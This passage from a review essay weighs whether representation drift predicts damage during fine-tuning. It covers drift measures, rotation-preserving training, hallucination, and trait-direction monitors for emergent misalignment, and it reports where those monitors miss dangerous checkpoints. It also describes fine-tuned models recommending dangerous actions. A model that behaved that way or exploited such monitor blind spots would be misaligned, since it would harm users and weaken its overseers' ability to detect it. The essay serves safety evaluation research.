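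To study the link between drift and damage, Raju injected random noise into 26 sentence encoders at 51 strengths, from 0 to 0.5, and measured the accuracy of a simple classifier that used their output. The table gives the average results at some of these strengths.

| Noise strength | Accuracy lost (%) | Shesha drift (%) | CKA drift (%) | Procrustes drift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
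| 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| 0.08 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 15.4 |
| 0.15 | 1.4 | 11.5 | 9.0 | 23.2 |
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 32.9 | 27.1 | 39.4 |
| 0.50 | 22.5 | 81.3 | 77.2 | 71.6 |

All three measures tracked the loss of accuracy closely, with rank correlations of 0.927 for Shesha, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes. The correlations were nearly as high (0.90 to 0.92) in 15 language models. Raju concludes that the measures predict the same damage but differ in how early and how reliably they do so. With each alarm set at 5%, Shesha's went off at a lower noise level than CKA's in 19 of the 26 encoders and at the same level in the other seven.

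### Percentages on different scales

Shesha and CKA measure different quantities, so a drift of 25% on Shesha and 13% on CKA doesn't mean that Shesha is twice as sensitive. Raju's data allow a rough conversion. In another experiment, Raju injected noise into 16 language models and ran them on the same four prompt sets. At every noise strength, the Shesha reading was 1.5 to 1.7 times the CKA reading for the same underlying change. Noise that gives 25% on Shesha would therefore give about 16% on CKA, not far from the 12.9% Raju found for instruction tuning.

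Most of the average gap therefore seems to be a difference of scale, but the Llama pairs are an exception. They drifted 34% on Shesha and only 6.5% on CKA, whereas noise that causes a 34% drift on Shesha causes about 22% on CKA. Instruction tuning apparently changed these models in a way that CKA largely failed to detect.

Shesha drift ignores a rotation of the whole layer, as CKA and Procrustes do, although Raju attributes its advantage over them to detecting such rotations. Raju's appendix defines drift using the complete activations at each checkpoint, and rotating a whole layer leaves every cosine distance unchanged. Another calculation, also called Shesha, does detect rotation. It splits one model's neurons into two random halves and checks whether both halves give the same pattern of distances, which can depend on which neurons carry which information.

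A more likely explanation is that CKA gives more weight to large directions, or that Shesha uses ranks instead of the distances themselves. The appendix defines a version of Shesha that uses ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation. Results for that version could help distinguish these explanations, but the results tables don't include it.

Raju is right that rotation can matter. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, points out that rotating or rescaling the activations that enter a fixed output layer changes the model's predictions. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) describes experiments that rotated activations inside a network while preserving all the distances between them, a change that Shesha drift would miss. The effect on the network's behaviour depended on the state of the model.

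### Early detection and false alarms

The difference in scale also affects the comparison of alarms. Shesha gives higher readings than CKA at nearly every noise level, so it reaches the 5% threshold first. On the averaged results, lowering CKA's threshold to about 3.6% would have set off its alarm at the same point as Shesha's 5% alarm.

Lower thresholds bring more false alarms, so Raju also counted how often each measure raised an alarm when accuracy had fallen by less than one percentage point. The paper gives two sets of figures. In the text, the rate is 44% for Procrustes and 7.3% for both Shesha and CKA. A figure caption gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha, based on 124 observations. The appendix contains no counts that would settle which is right. Both versions put the Procrustes rate at about six times Shesha's, and the text gives Shesha no advantage over CKA. (The paper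 also has two values for the Shesha drift caused by rounding a model's weights to 8 bits, 0.74% in the text and 2.1% in an appendix table.)

Raju attributes the false alarms from Procrustes to noise that accumulates across the many small directions in a layer. They may have a simpler cause. In the table above, when the noise doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, Procrustes drift also doubles, while Shesha and CKA drift roughly quadruple. For small changes, Procrustes drift grows in proportion to the change and the other two grow with its square, so Procrustes readings are much higher at low noise. A single threshold for all three therefore flags smaller changes with Procrustes than with the other two.

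It is fairer to compare the measures across all possible thresholds. Raju did this for a set of small changes to language models, using the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if a measure separates harmful from harmless changes perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. Shesha scored 0.990, Procrustes 0.988 and CKA 0.987. When each threshold was set to give 5% false alarms, Shesha caught 90.2% of the harmful changes and Procrustes 85.4%. Shesha may have a small advantage, but it is far smaller than the sixfold difference in false alarms.

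### Noise is not training

All the experiments that link drift to lost accuracy damage the model artificially. Raju added noise, rounded the weights or inserted LoRA matrices of various sizes, and the paper does not describe any training of those matrices. The high correlations are less informative than they look, because adding more noise both increases drift and lowers accuracy. The noise setting itself would predict accuracy about as well. Monitoring requires knowing whether drift of unknown origin signals damage, and testing that requires cases in which a model could drift without getting worse.

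Fine-tuning produces many such cases because its purpose is to change the model. A model that learns a new answer format has to represent some inputs differently, and this change is useful, unlike the changes caused by random noise.

"Early" in these experiments also refers to noise level rather than time. Shesha passed 5% at a lower noise level than the level where accuracy clearly fell. A small amount of noise moves every activation slightly without pushing many examples across the classifier's boundary, so almost any continuous measure will respond at lower noise than accuracy does. This is a warning only if the damage is going to get worse, because a model that drifts by 5% and then stops may never lose any accuracy.

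Raju's own results also show a limit to what label-free geometry can predict. The split-half version of Shesha, which uses no labels, barely correlated (0.10) with how strongly 35 sentence encoders responded to steering (adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour). A version that used labels from the task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, reached 0.96. Raju treats predicting control and detecting drift as separate uses, and holds that only the first needs labels. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect any change at all, but the same limit may well apply to detecting damage to a particular ability.

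### Evidence from real fine-tuning

The best support for the view comes from training runs. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, studied CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text that can sort pictures into categories it was never specifically trained on. Fine-tuning CLIP for one task tends to erode this ability. Xia did 48 fine-tuning runs on satellite images or pet breeds, using LoRA or updating the whole image network, with four learning rates and three random seeds. Xia measured damage as the share of its original accuracy that CLIP kept on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday pictures in 100 categories.

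CKA between the original and fine-tuned models, computed on about 200 unlabelled images from the new task, ranked the runs by retained accuracy with a correlation of 0.960. After the first of six epochs, the correlation with final retention was already 0.959. Xia then repeated the test on textures and traffic signs without changing the method, and obtained 0.952 at the end of training and 0.938 after one epoch.

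As the view requires, training caused both the drift and the damage here, and CKA needed no labels. But CKA did not clearly give earlier warning than a behavioural test. A test on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images after the first epoch predicted final retention slightly better than CKA did, at 0.967, so much of the damage was probably visible in the model's answers by then. The median run had completed 40% of its total weight change in that epoch. CKA could still substitute for a labelled test if a team did not have one.

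The correlation is also high partly because the runs varied widely. The largest learning rate was more than 30 times the smallest, and full fine-tuning generally did far more damage than LoRA. Among runs that shared a dataset and a method, CKA's average correlation with retention was lower, at 0.787. The relative change in the weights, which can be measured without any inputs, had a correlation with retention of 0.84 in absolute value across the 48 runs. Xia found no statistically significant difference between this correlation and CKA's.

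A single CKA threshold also would not work for every task. At the LoRA settings Xia selected, the pet model had a CKA of 0.935 and kept 97.7% of its original accuracy. The texture model had drifted slightly less, with a CKA of 0.945, but kept only 85.0%. Xia recommends CKA for ranking candidate runs and describes all the findings as correlational.

A change in geometry can also come before an improvement. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) followed networks as they learned tasks such as addition and sorting. In all eight hard-task cases, the effective number of dimensions in the representation collapsed before the network acquired the ability. Yang found a similar pattern in a network learning modular arithmetic, where the geometric signal changed about 8,400 steps before accuracy on new problems began to rise. A monitor that treated every collapse or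 sudden shift as damage would have raised an alarm before these networks improved.

Whether drift gives warning of damage also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Wu taught a language model seven tasks in sequence, either with LoRA or by updating only a built-in memory table. On general mathematics and code prompts, the memory updates changed the representations by 26% and 15%, compared with 97% and 39% for a single LoRA adapter trained throughout. Yet both methods caused about the same amount of forgetting on earlier tasks. Forgetting correlated with drift on those tasks' own inputs, measured from the checkpoint at which the model had just learned each one (0.85, and 0.71 in a second model). Measuring drift only on general prompts would have made the memory updates look much safer for the earlier tasks than they were.

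### Rotation-preserving fine-tuning

If drift does the damage, then limiting drift should prevent it. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* tests a method that holds back changes to the main directions of each weight matrix. It adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

λ ‖Uₖᵀ(W − W₀)Vₖ‖²

W₀ is the original weight matrix, W is the current one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Uₖ and Vₖ contain the k leading singular directions of W₀ on its output and input sides, with k = 768 in the main experiments. The model remains free to change in all other directions.

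The paper fine-tuned three models on mathematics problems, then tested them on mathematics and six other benchmarks covering knowledge, instruction following and safety. The table gives average scores for the two Qwen models and how far the average hidden state moved from the base model. It includes dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), a competing method that scales each token's training signal by the probability the model already gives that token.

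| Method | Movement of hidden states | Qwen 7B: mathematics | Qwen 7B: other tasks | Qwen 3B: mathematics | Qwen 3B: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 36.5 | 54.1 | 26.7 | 47.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | More | 37.8 | 52.7 | 25.7 | 41.1 |
| DFT | Generally most | 35.8 | 53.7 | 25.9 | 43.8 |
| Rotation-preserving | Least | 39.2 | 53.4 | 26.9 | 42.8 |

Compared with ordinary SFT, the rotation-preserving models drifted less, improved more at mathematics and lost less performance on other tasks. In the 7B model, the score on other tasks (with one answer per question) rose steadily as k, the number of directions the penalty covered, increased. It went from 51.1 without the penalty to 55.2 with every direction covered, close to the base model's 55.3.

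DFT does not fit the pattern. It generally moved the hidden states furthest, but it preserved the other tasks best in both Qwen models. The paper explains that DFT learned too little mathematics to do much harm, and the scores support this. But that explanation implies that a model can drift far while learning and forgetting little.

Llama 3.1 8B complicates the case further, because ordinary SFT raised its average score on the other tasks from 41.6 to 43.3. The rotation-preserving version reached 43.4. Penalising changes in every direction gave no benefit, scoring 41.1 in the one-answer test against 41.6 for ordinary SFT, and it prevented most of the gain in mathematics. The rotation-preserving model led ordinary SFT by 3.6 points in that same test but by only 0.1 with four answers per question, so some of the smaller differences in this paper may be noise.

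The penalty is an intervention, so it gives better evidence than a correlation, but it acts on the weights. Restricting the weights affects the hidden states, the outputs and how much the model learns. Any of these effects could explain the better scores, and the reduced movement in the hidden states could be a side effect.

A distance is also harder to interpret once it is part of the training loss. Training then reduces it directly, so a low value mostly shows that the penalty worked. This applies to the small rotation of the main weight directions in these models. The penalty also affects hidden-state drift, though less directly.

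A penalty on activation drift would make the same problem worse, because training could satisfy the penalty while changing the model in ways the measure misses. A model trained to keep its overlap with the base model at 1 could still represent inputs differently within the subspace, as in the toy example. Checking such a model would require a behavioural test or a measure not used in training.

### Fine-tuning and hallucination

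In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied a more specific kind of damage, in which a model gives wrong answers to questions it answered correctly before fine-tuning. They call these errors hallucinations. When they trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a mixture of known and unknown facts, its accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. Training on known facts alone caused no such decline.

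To find out why, they taught the model 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The model learned both sets completely, but it forgot more about real places after learning the realistic names, losing 10.3 percentage points compared with 2.1 after learning the codes. Names that mixed realistic and random parts fell in between. With a million invented facts, the loss was 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for codes.

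The team also measured drift in a middle layer, as the average of 1 minus the cosine between each real place's original and current activations. Drift rose to about 5% in the first epoch whichever set the model was learning. It then stayed there with the random codes but rose to about 11% with the realistic names.

The initial 5% therefore did little harm, and Kaplan and colleagues attribute it to learning the format of the task. Most of the forgetting accompanied the further rise. An alarm at 4% would have gone off in both runs, while one at 8% would have distinguished them, but choosing 8% would have required already knowing the harmless level for this task. Kaplan and colleagues also did not test whether drift rises before accuracy falls, so their results support a link between the two but not early warning.

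Kaplan and colleagues distinguish representations that move together from representations that rearrange. If fine-tuning rotated the activations of all real places in the same way, each would drift but the cosines between them would stay the same. Those cosines would change if, for example, Milan moved closer to Athens and further from Rome. The cosines changed by about 0.07 on average after ordinary fine-tuning on realistic names, and by about 0.02 with self-distillation, which penalises the model for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore rearranged the representations of the places, which a drift score that averages each place's movement cannot show by itself.

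Self-distillation also held drift near 5% and cut forgetting from about 10 points to about 3, while the model still learned the new facts. Self-distillation acts on the outputs, and both drift and forgetting fell as a result, so this does not establish that drift caused the forgetting. A penalty on changes to the weights left forgetting near 10 points, which makes it less likely that self-distillation helped merely by restraining training. But the weight updates that teach the model similar names could disturb both its answers and its middle-layer activations, without the change in activations causing the change in answers.

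A causal test would have to change the representations. One could restore the original middle-layer activations for Milan in the fine-tuned model and see whether it again places Milan in Italy. One could also compare runs matched for drift, the main approach of those who think drift shows change but not harm. Neither the rotation-preserving paper nor Kaplan and colleagues report either kind of experiment.

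## The view that only drift tied to a behaviour is informative

When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model invented places with random codes for names, its representations of real places drifted by about 5%, yet it forgot very little. A measure of overall drift doesn't separate this harmless change from damaging change. On this view, most of what fine-tuning does to a model's activations is irrelevant to any particular risk, and averaging over all of it hides the changes that are relevant. The proposed remedy is to choose the behaviour that matters beforehand, find the directions in activation space linked to it, and measure movement only along those directions.

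Measuring only drift tied to a chosen behaviour is less general. A team that tracks only directions linked to harmful advice may not notice that its model now gives the wrong country when asked where Milan is.

### Emergent misalignment and persona vectors

Most of this work studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write insecure code. The models also began to recommend dangerous actions in conversations unrelated to programming. Turner and colleagues (2025) built datasets of bad medical and financial advice that have the same effect. A developer who tests such a model only on its training task would not see the problem. The training loss is little help either, because it measures only how well the model imitates its training examples.

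Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors to track changes of this kind. A persona vector is a direction in activation space linked to a character trait, such as being evil. To find the vector for evil, researchers prompt a model to give evil answers and helpful answers to the same questions, average the activations over each set of answers, and subtract one average from the other. If fine-tuning moves the model's activations along this vector, the model's character has probably shifted in the same direction.

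### From contrasting prompts to an alarm

Nghiem and colleagues extend this idea from one direction to seven and use it to monitor models during fine-tuning. Their procedure has four steps.

1. **Find the directions.** They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and paired every prompt with the same 30 questions. This gives 150 activations on each side, recorded in a single layer just before the model starts to answer. The trait's direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1: d = (h₊ − h₋) / ‖h₊ − h₋‖.
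2. **Measure each checkpoint.** They run 115 neutral prompts, such as a request to explain backpropagation or a question about favourite music, and average the activations. They then calculate how far this average has moved from the base model's average along each direction: Δs = (h_checkpoint − h_base) · d. Seven traits give seven numbers, called the drift vector. Dividing by the length of the base model's average makes models comparable, since the size of that average varies about 80-fold between them.
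3. **Measure misbehaviour.** On a set of calibration runs, each checkpoint also answers 72 open-ended questions, for example what it would ask for if it had one wish. GPT-4o grades every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment. The misbehaviour rate is the share of answers that score below 30, leaving out refusals, stray code and incoherent text. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if its rate is above 6%.
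4. **Fit a regressor.** For each model, they fit a statistical model that predicts the misbehaviour rate from the seven numbers. Their main choice is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

After calibration, a new run needs only the second step and the fitted regressor. The alarm goes off when the predicted rate exceeds 6%. Each check takes much less work than a behavioural test because the model doesn't have to write answers and nobody has to grade them.

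Trait monitoring measures how the average activation moves along seven fixed directions, so it is not a subspace distance. In the toy layer, suppose the third neuron's axis is a trait direction. Raising the whole rectangle changes the trait score without changing the overlap, and tilting the subspace does the reverse. Neither the successes nor the failures of trait monitoring are therefore evidence about whether principal angles would predict misbehaviour.

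### How well the alarm worked

Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture that included some harmful requests. They tested it on three others: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. Four models, three datasets and three random seeds gave 36 test runs with 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

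The monitor missed 4 of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised 5 false alarms among the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.989. The labels do not seem to depend on the choice of judge, since all 36 runs stayed on the same side of the 6% line when Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the final answers.

The table compares the monitor with others that used different inputs. For most of the others, it shows the regressor that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints.

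| Input to the regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| A single "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven PCA directions of drift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Main axis of trait drift only | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Total distance the average moved | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

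The PCA directions are the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the average activation in the calibration runs. They describe drift more completely than the trait directions do but predict misbehaviour less well, as one would expect if only drift tied to a behaviour is informative.

An even more relevant comparison replaces the seven traits with seven concepts that have little to do with alignment, such as verbosity, formality and humour. The same type of regressor missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints with these directions and 43.9% with random directions. All three monitors used seven inputs, so the number of inputs can't explain the advantage of the alignment traits.

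The total distance moved, which uses no trait, missed 13 times as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven traits did, but its AUROC was only 0.03 lower, so it ranked checkpoints from safe to dangerous nearly as well. Most of its misses came from predictions that fell on the wrong side of the 6% line. The results also depend on the regressor. With a linear regressor, the trait monitor missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints, with a false alarm rate of 21.1% and an AUROC of 0.936. It did worse overall than the PCA directions with the same regressor.

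The names of the traits are also a poor guide to which directions are needed. When Nghiem and colleagues removed traits one at a time, using only the calibration data to decide the order, honesty and corrigibility together missed no more dangerous checkpoints than all seven traits did, and honesty alone missed only 2.8%. Harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking, used without the other four, missed 63 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, including every one in Llama, even though their names sound at least as relevant. The most useful traits also differed from model to model. Nghiem and colleagues therefore treat the seven directions as a shared coordinate system, not as seven separate measures of character.

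The monitor rarely gave advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm went off before misbehaviour crossed 6% in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. The median lead was zero and the mean was 0.4 training steps, but checkpoints were ten steps apart, so the test could not have detected a lead of less than ten. All five false alarms came from runs that later crossed 6%, so a team acting on them would have responded early to a real problem. Nghiem and colleagues recommend the monitor as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints to test for misbehaviour.

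### Equal drift, different behaviour

Most of the movement in trait space follows a single axis, which accounts for 78.6% of the variance between calibration runs. Moving along it mainly means less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. Harmless training also moves models along this axis, so it is not specifically a direction of misalignment. In Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on school mathematics shifted the model in almost the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, though by a different distance.

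Distance along this axis does not determine how often a model misbehaves either. Two Llama runs ended up at nearly the same point, about 0.49 of the base model's average activation, but the one trained on insecure code misbehaved in 4.0% of its answers and the one trained on subtle misinformation in 29.2%. Their full seven-number profiles differed, which is the main argument for keeping all seven numbers. However, the calibration data included the insecure-code dataset, so the regressor already had examples of that harmless profile.

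The main test also favoured measures of overall drift. All 12 runs that stayed safe used the number sequences, which were meant to cause misalignment but failed to do so in these models. These runs drifted relatively little. To get safe runs with more drift, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a cautious answer to each prompt. They then trained each model on either the reckless or the cautious answers. The prompts were identical, so only the content of the answers could explain a difference.

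| Model | Drift after reckless answers | Drift after cautious answers | Misbehaviour after reckless answers | Misbehaviour after cautious answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.41 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.12 | 21.7% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.28 | 0.18 | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.23 | 0.08 | 26.4% | 0% |

Drift here is the approximate length of the seven-number vector. Llama drifted further after learning cautious answers than the other three models did after learning reckless ones, so no single threshold on the size of drift would work for all four. Within each model, however, the reckless runs drifted further than the cautious ones, so a threshold chosen for that model could have distinguished the final checkpoints by size alone. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using one threshold for every model than against measuring the size of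 drift.

Across all checkpoints of these runs, the trait monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and had a false alarm rate of 0.9%. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints. Those checkpoints were just above the 6% threshold.

Long training can cause false alarms. When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless general instructions for 626 steps, misbehaviour stayed below 6% but drift kept accumulating. An alarm based on the main axis alone went off at about 69% of these checkpoints. Adding the number of training steps and the drift per step removed every false alarm in three models and reduced the rate to 2.8% in Gemma. The alarm still caught all the dangerous checkpoints in an equally long run on financial advice. Using all seven trait numbers with the step count did not reliably help, and one version raised false alarms at 95% of Llama's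 harmless checkpoints. The fuller profile had separated the two Llama runs above but was a liability here, probably because the regressor had learned details of short runs that did not apply to long ones.

### When the calibration no longer fits

The monitor's main weakness is that it depends on runs resembling those used to calibrate it. Two of the three test datasets contained harmful advice, as did the calibration data. Nghiem and colleagues therefore rebuilt the monitor without harmful advice, using the other datasets and the extreme-sports one. It then missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs, with an AUROC of 0.978, so the signal carries over to some extent between kinds of misbehaviour.

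When they also left out extreme sports, the monitor missed 68.0% of dangerous checkpoints. It missed all of them in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but only 1.9% in Mistral. The remaining calibration data contained 65 dangerous checkpoints for Mistral, three for Llama and none for the other two. A random forest predicts by averaging its training examples, so it cannot predict a misbehaviour rate above 6% if none of those examples exceeds 6%. A team would need to have produced some misaligned models and measured how badly they behave before it could rely on the alarm.

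Changing the training method shifts the scale of the drift readings. All the calibration runs used LoRA, where drift built up over roughly 60 steps. Under full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, drift levelled off by step 10, the first checkpoint after the start. From then on, the size of the drift did not show how far misalignment had progressed. Monitors calibrated on LoRA runs missed 21.7% of the dangerous checkpoints in the full fine-tuning runs and raised no false alarms. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but finding this threshold required knowing the misbehaviour rates that the monitor was supposed to predict.

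Several other changes had similar effects:

- **New wording.** After GPT-4.1 paraphrased the system prompts used to find the directions, misses rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. The AUROC barely changed, at 0.984.
- **A new model.** A random forest calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Calibrating on that model's own runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. For Phi-4, which is about the same size, the borrowed monitor missed none.
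- **A misaligned starting point.** A monitor calibrated on clean models never went off when the model was already misaligned before the run began. Recalibration gave at best a poor compromise, such as missing 21% of dangerous checkpoints with 10% false alarms, even with the line for "dangerous" raised to 22%.

In most of these cases, the ranking of checkpoints was more reliable than the alarm threshold. Xia and Kaplan and colleagues had the same difficulty with overall drift, where the same level was harmless for one task and damaging for another. Choosing directions linked to a behaviour reduces the problem but does not remove it, and solving it always requires more behavioural testing.

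### Subspaces that are re-estimated at every checkpoint

Researchers can also tie drift to a behaviour without using fixed directions. Wang and colleagues re-estimate the behaviour's subspace at each checkpoint and measure how far it has rotated, so their results do concern principal angles.

Wang and colleagues build each behaviour's subspace from the neurons that a classifier links to that behaviour. For sycophancy, they train the classifier to tell sycophantic answers from truthful ones, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and select the neurons whose weights remain positive. They then keep enough of the main directions to cover 90% of the variance.

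The subspaces appear to affect behaviour as well as correlate with it. In all 23 models tested, amplifying the activations' component in the repetition subspace led to a higher rate of repetition than suppressing it. The average difference between the strongest settings was 12 percentage points.

Because overlap with the base model was much higher after DPO than after SFT in Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, while DPO mostly keeps the inherited geometry and changes how the model uses it. To judge the overlaps, one needs the rank of the subspaces. They do not state it for these runs, but it follows from two figures that they do report, because projection distance squared equals k × (1 − overlap). For the run that used SFT to increase sycophancy, this gives

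k = 2.5636² / (1 − 0.7734) = 29

The table lists each run's rank, calculated this way. The last column shows the run's sycophancy score or its share of repeated three-character sequences. Retention compares how well the base model's subspace and the checkpoint's own subspace separate answers that show the behaviour from those that don't.

| Training goal and method | Rank | Overlap with base | Retention | Behaviour |
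|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sycophancy, SFT | 29 | 0.773 | 0.966 | 0.646 |
| Less sycophancy, SFT | 29 | 0.804 | 0.814 | 0.330 |
| More sycophancy, DPO | 29 | 0.938 | 0.998 | 0.474 |
| Less sycophancy, DPO | 29 | 0.939 | 0.995 | 0.436 |
| More repetition, SFT | 24 | 0.693 | 0.938 | 0.723 |
| Less repetition, SFT | 23 | 0.711 | 0.942 | 0.372 |
| More repetition, DPO | 25 | 0.960 | 1.096 | 0.403 |
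| Less repetition, DPO | 25 | 0.920 | 1.049 | 0.434 |

For sycophancy, the classifier selected 92 neurons, so two unrelated subspaces of rank 29 would overlap by 29/92 = 0.32 on average. All four sycophancy runs overlap far more than that. Even after SFT, the overlap is nearly 0.8, so the new subspace is clearly related to the old one, and "rewriting" seems too strong a word for the change.

A rank of 29 is also odd because, in the base model, eight directions cover 90% of the variance in the activations of these 92 neurons. Wang and colleagues also study how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output, and it takes 29 directions to cover 90% of the variance in those contributions. The sycophancy overlaps may therefore describe the contributions rather than the activations.

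### Why the repetition figures are hard to interpret

The repetition figures are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues list 26 selected neurons for these runs. Two 24-dimensional subspaces of a 26-dimensional space must share at least 22 directions, so their overlap must be 0.92 or more. But the reported overlap for the first SFT run is 0.693, which requires a space of at least 32 dimensions. We can't calculate the overlap expected by chance without knowing the actual number of dimensions.

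One possible explanation is that the classifier picked different neurons at different checkpoints. Wang and colleagues' procedure allows retraining the classifier and fills in zeros wherever one checkpoint's subspace leaves out a neuron that another includes. Replacing one neuron with another would then look like a direction turning by 90 degrees, even if no activation had changed.

The two DPO runs fit this explanation closely. In the run that increased repetition, the 25 principal angles average 3.59 degrees, so they add up to about 90 degrees, and their squared sines add up to 1. Twenty-four unchanged directions and one at a right angle would give these totals. In the other DPO run, the angles add up to 180 degrees and the squared sines to 2, as they would if two directions had been replaced by perpendicular ones. In the sycophancy runs, the angles are instead spread more evenly, which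 looks more like real rotation.

### Did DPO preserve the subspace or just do less?

The contrast between SFT and DPO may have a simpler cause than the one Wang and colleagues propose. Their DPO runs barely changed the behaviour, and a run that does little to a behaviour should leave its subspace mostly unchanged, whatever the training method. The SFT runs trained to increase and to decrease sycophancy ended 0.316 apart on the sycophancy score, whereas the two DPO runs ended 0.038 apart. For repetition, the DPO run meant to reduce it ended with a slightly higher rate than the one meant to increase it.

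The early checkpoints support the same conclusion. After six steps, the two DPO runs for sycophancy had the same overlap (0.950), mean angle and probability of a sycophantic answer, although they had opposite training goals. Training had probably had almost no effect by then, so most of the gap between 0.950 and 1 may come from the measurement itself. Over the remaining 54 steps, overlap fell by only about another 0.01.

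A fairer comparison would use SFT and DPO runs that changed sycophancy by the same amount. If DPO still had the higher overlap, the claim that it reweights an existing subspace would be much stronger. The current results do support the narrower claim that SFT can substantially rotate a behaviour's subspace while changing the behaviour.

### Whether fixed directions go stale

That narrower claim is a problem for trait monitoring, which takes its directions from the base model and never updates them. If training changes which directions encode a behaviour, the monitor measures the wrong ones. A model could then become more sycophantic without moving along the base model's sycophancy direction.

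Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, show in a related setting how quickly useful directions can change. They trained a small transformer on several tasks, then on just one until it got worse at another, and finally for a short time on the full mixture to bring the lost ability back. They compared the change in the weights during recovery with subspaces they had estimated in advance from the task's gradients.

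A subspace estimated before the forgetting contained almost none of the recovery. One estimated just before recovery began contained a modest part of it, and the useful directions then shifted substantially within 100 training steps. Experiments with LoRA on two small language models gave similar results. In those experiments, a subspace built from the first few steps of the recovery captured 77% of the total change, so the recovery followed a small number of directions, but they could not be fixed beforehand.

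These are mostly directions in the weights. They describe how to change a model to improve it at a task, whereas a trait direction describes which activations accompany a behaviour. Weight directions could go out of date much faster than trait directions. The two are connected, since any small change in the weights shifts the activations predictably. When Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko took one gradient step on a small Qwen model, the resulting shift in activations had a cosine of 0.58 (an angle of about 55 degrees) with a direction found separately by contrasting true and false statements. This connection is too weak to conclude that trait directions are out of date because weight directions are.

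Wang and colleagues' retention figures address activations more directly. To calculate retention, they project a checkpoint's activations onto the base model's subspace and measure how far apart the two groups of answers are, relative to the spread within each group:

G = Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ is the covariance within the groups. Retention is the separation computed from these in the old subspace, divided by the same quantity in the checkpoint's own subspace. A retention of 1 means the old subspace separates the two behaviour groups as well as the new one does. Retention can exceed 1 because the method chooses the new subspace for its variance, not for how well it separates the groups.

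Retention after SFT was between 0.81 and 0.97, even where overlap had dropped to about 0.7, so the old subspaces had lost little of their ability to separate the behaviour. This partly answers the objection, because it shows that directions can turn considerably and still be useful. The sycophancy figures are stronger evidence than the repetition figures, because the repetition subspace includes most of the available directions and would separate almost anything.

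However, retention shows only that the two groups of answers are still far apart within the old subspace, not that they are still on the same sides. If sycophantic answers used to lie to the right of truthful ones and now lie to the left, retention can still be 1. A monitor that uses a fixed direction would then mistake sycophantic answers for truthful ones and truthful answers for sycophantic ones.

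Wang and colleagues give a small example of something close to this. They took four pairs of truthful and sycophantic answers and plotted successive checkpoints' representations of them along the base model's directions. After DPO, the answers stayed in the region the base model had used. After SFT for more sycophancy, both kinds of answer moved to a different region, away from the base model's sycophantic side, even when the model had come to prefer the sycophantic answer more strongly. Four pairs are too few to show how common this is.

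Trait monitoring has an advantage here because its regressor learns from measured misbehaviour which movements accompany danger, whatever the directions originally meant. The low miss rate in the main test shows that directions from the base model stayed useful for LoRA runs of a little over 100 steps. The failure on models that started out misaligned could mean the directions had gone stale, or it could arise because drift is measured from the starting point and those models had less far to move. Re-extracting the seven directions from a misaligned checkpoint and measuring their angles to the originals would help distinguish these explanations.

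## The view that drift shows change but not harm

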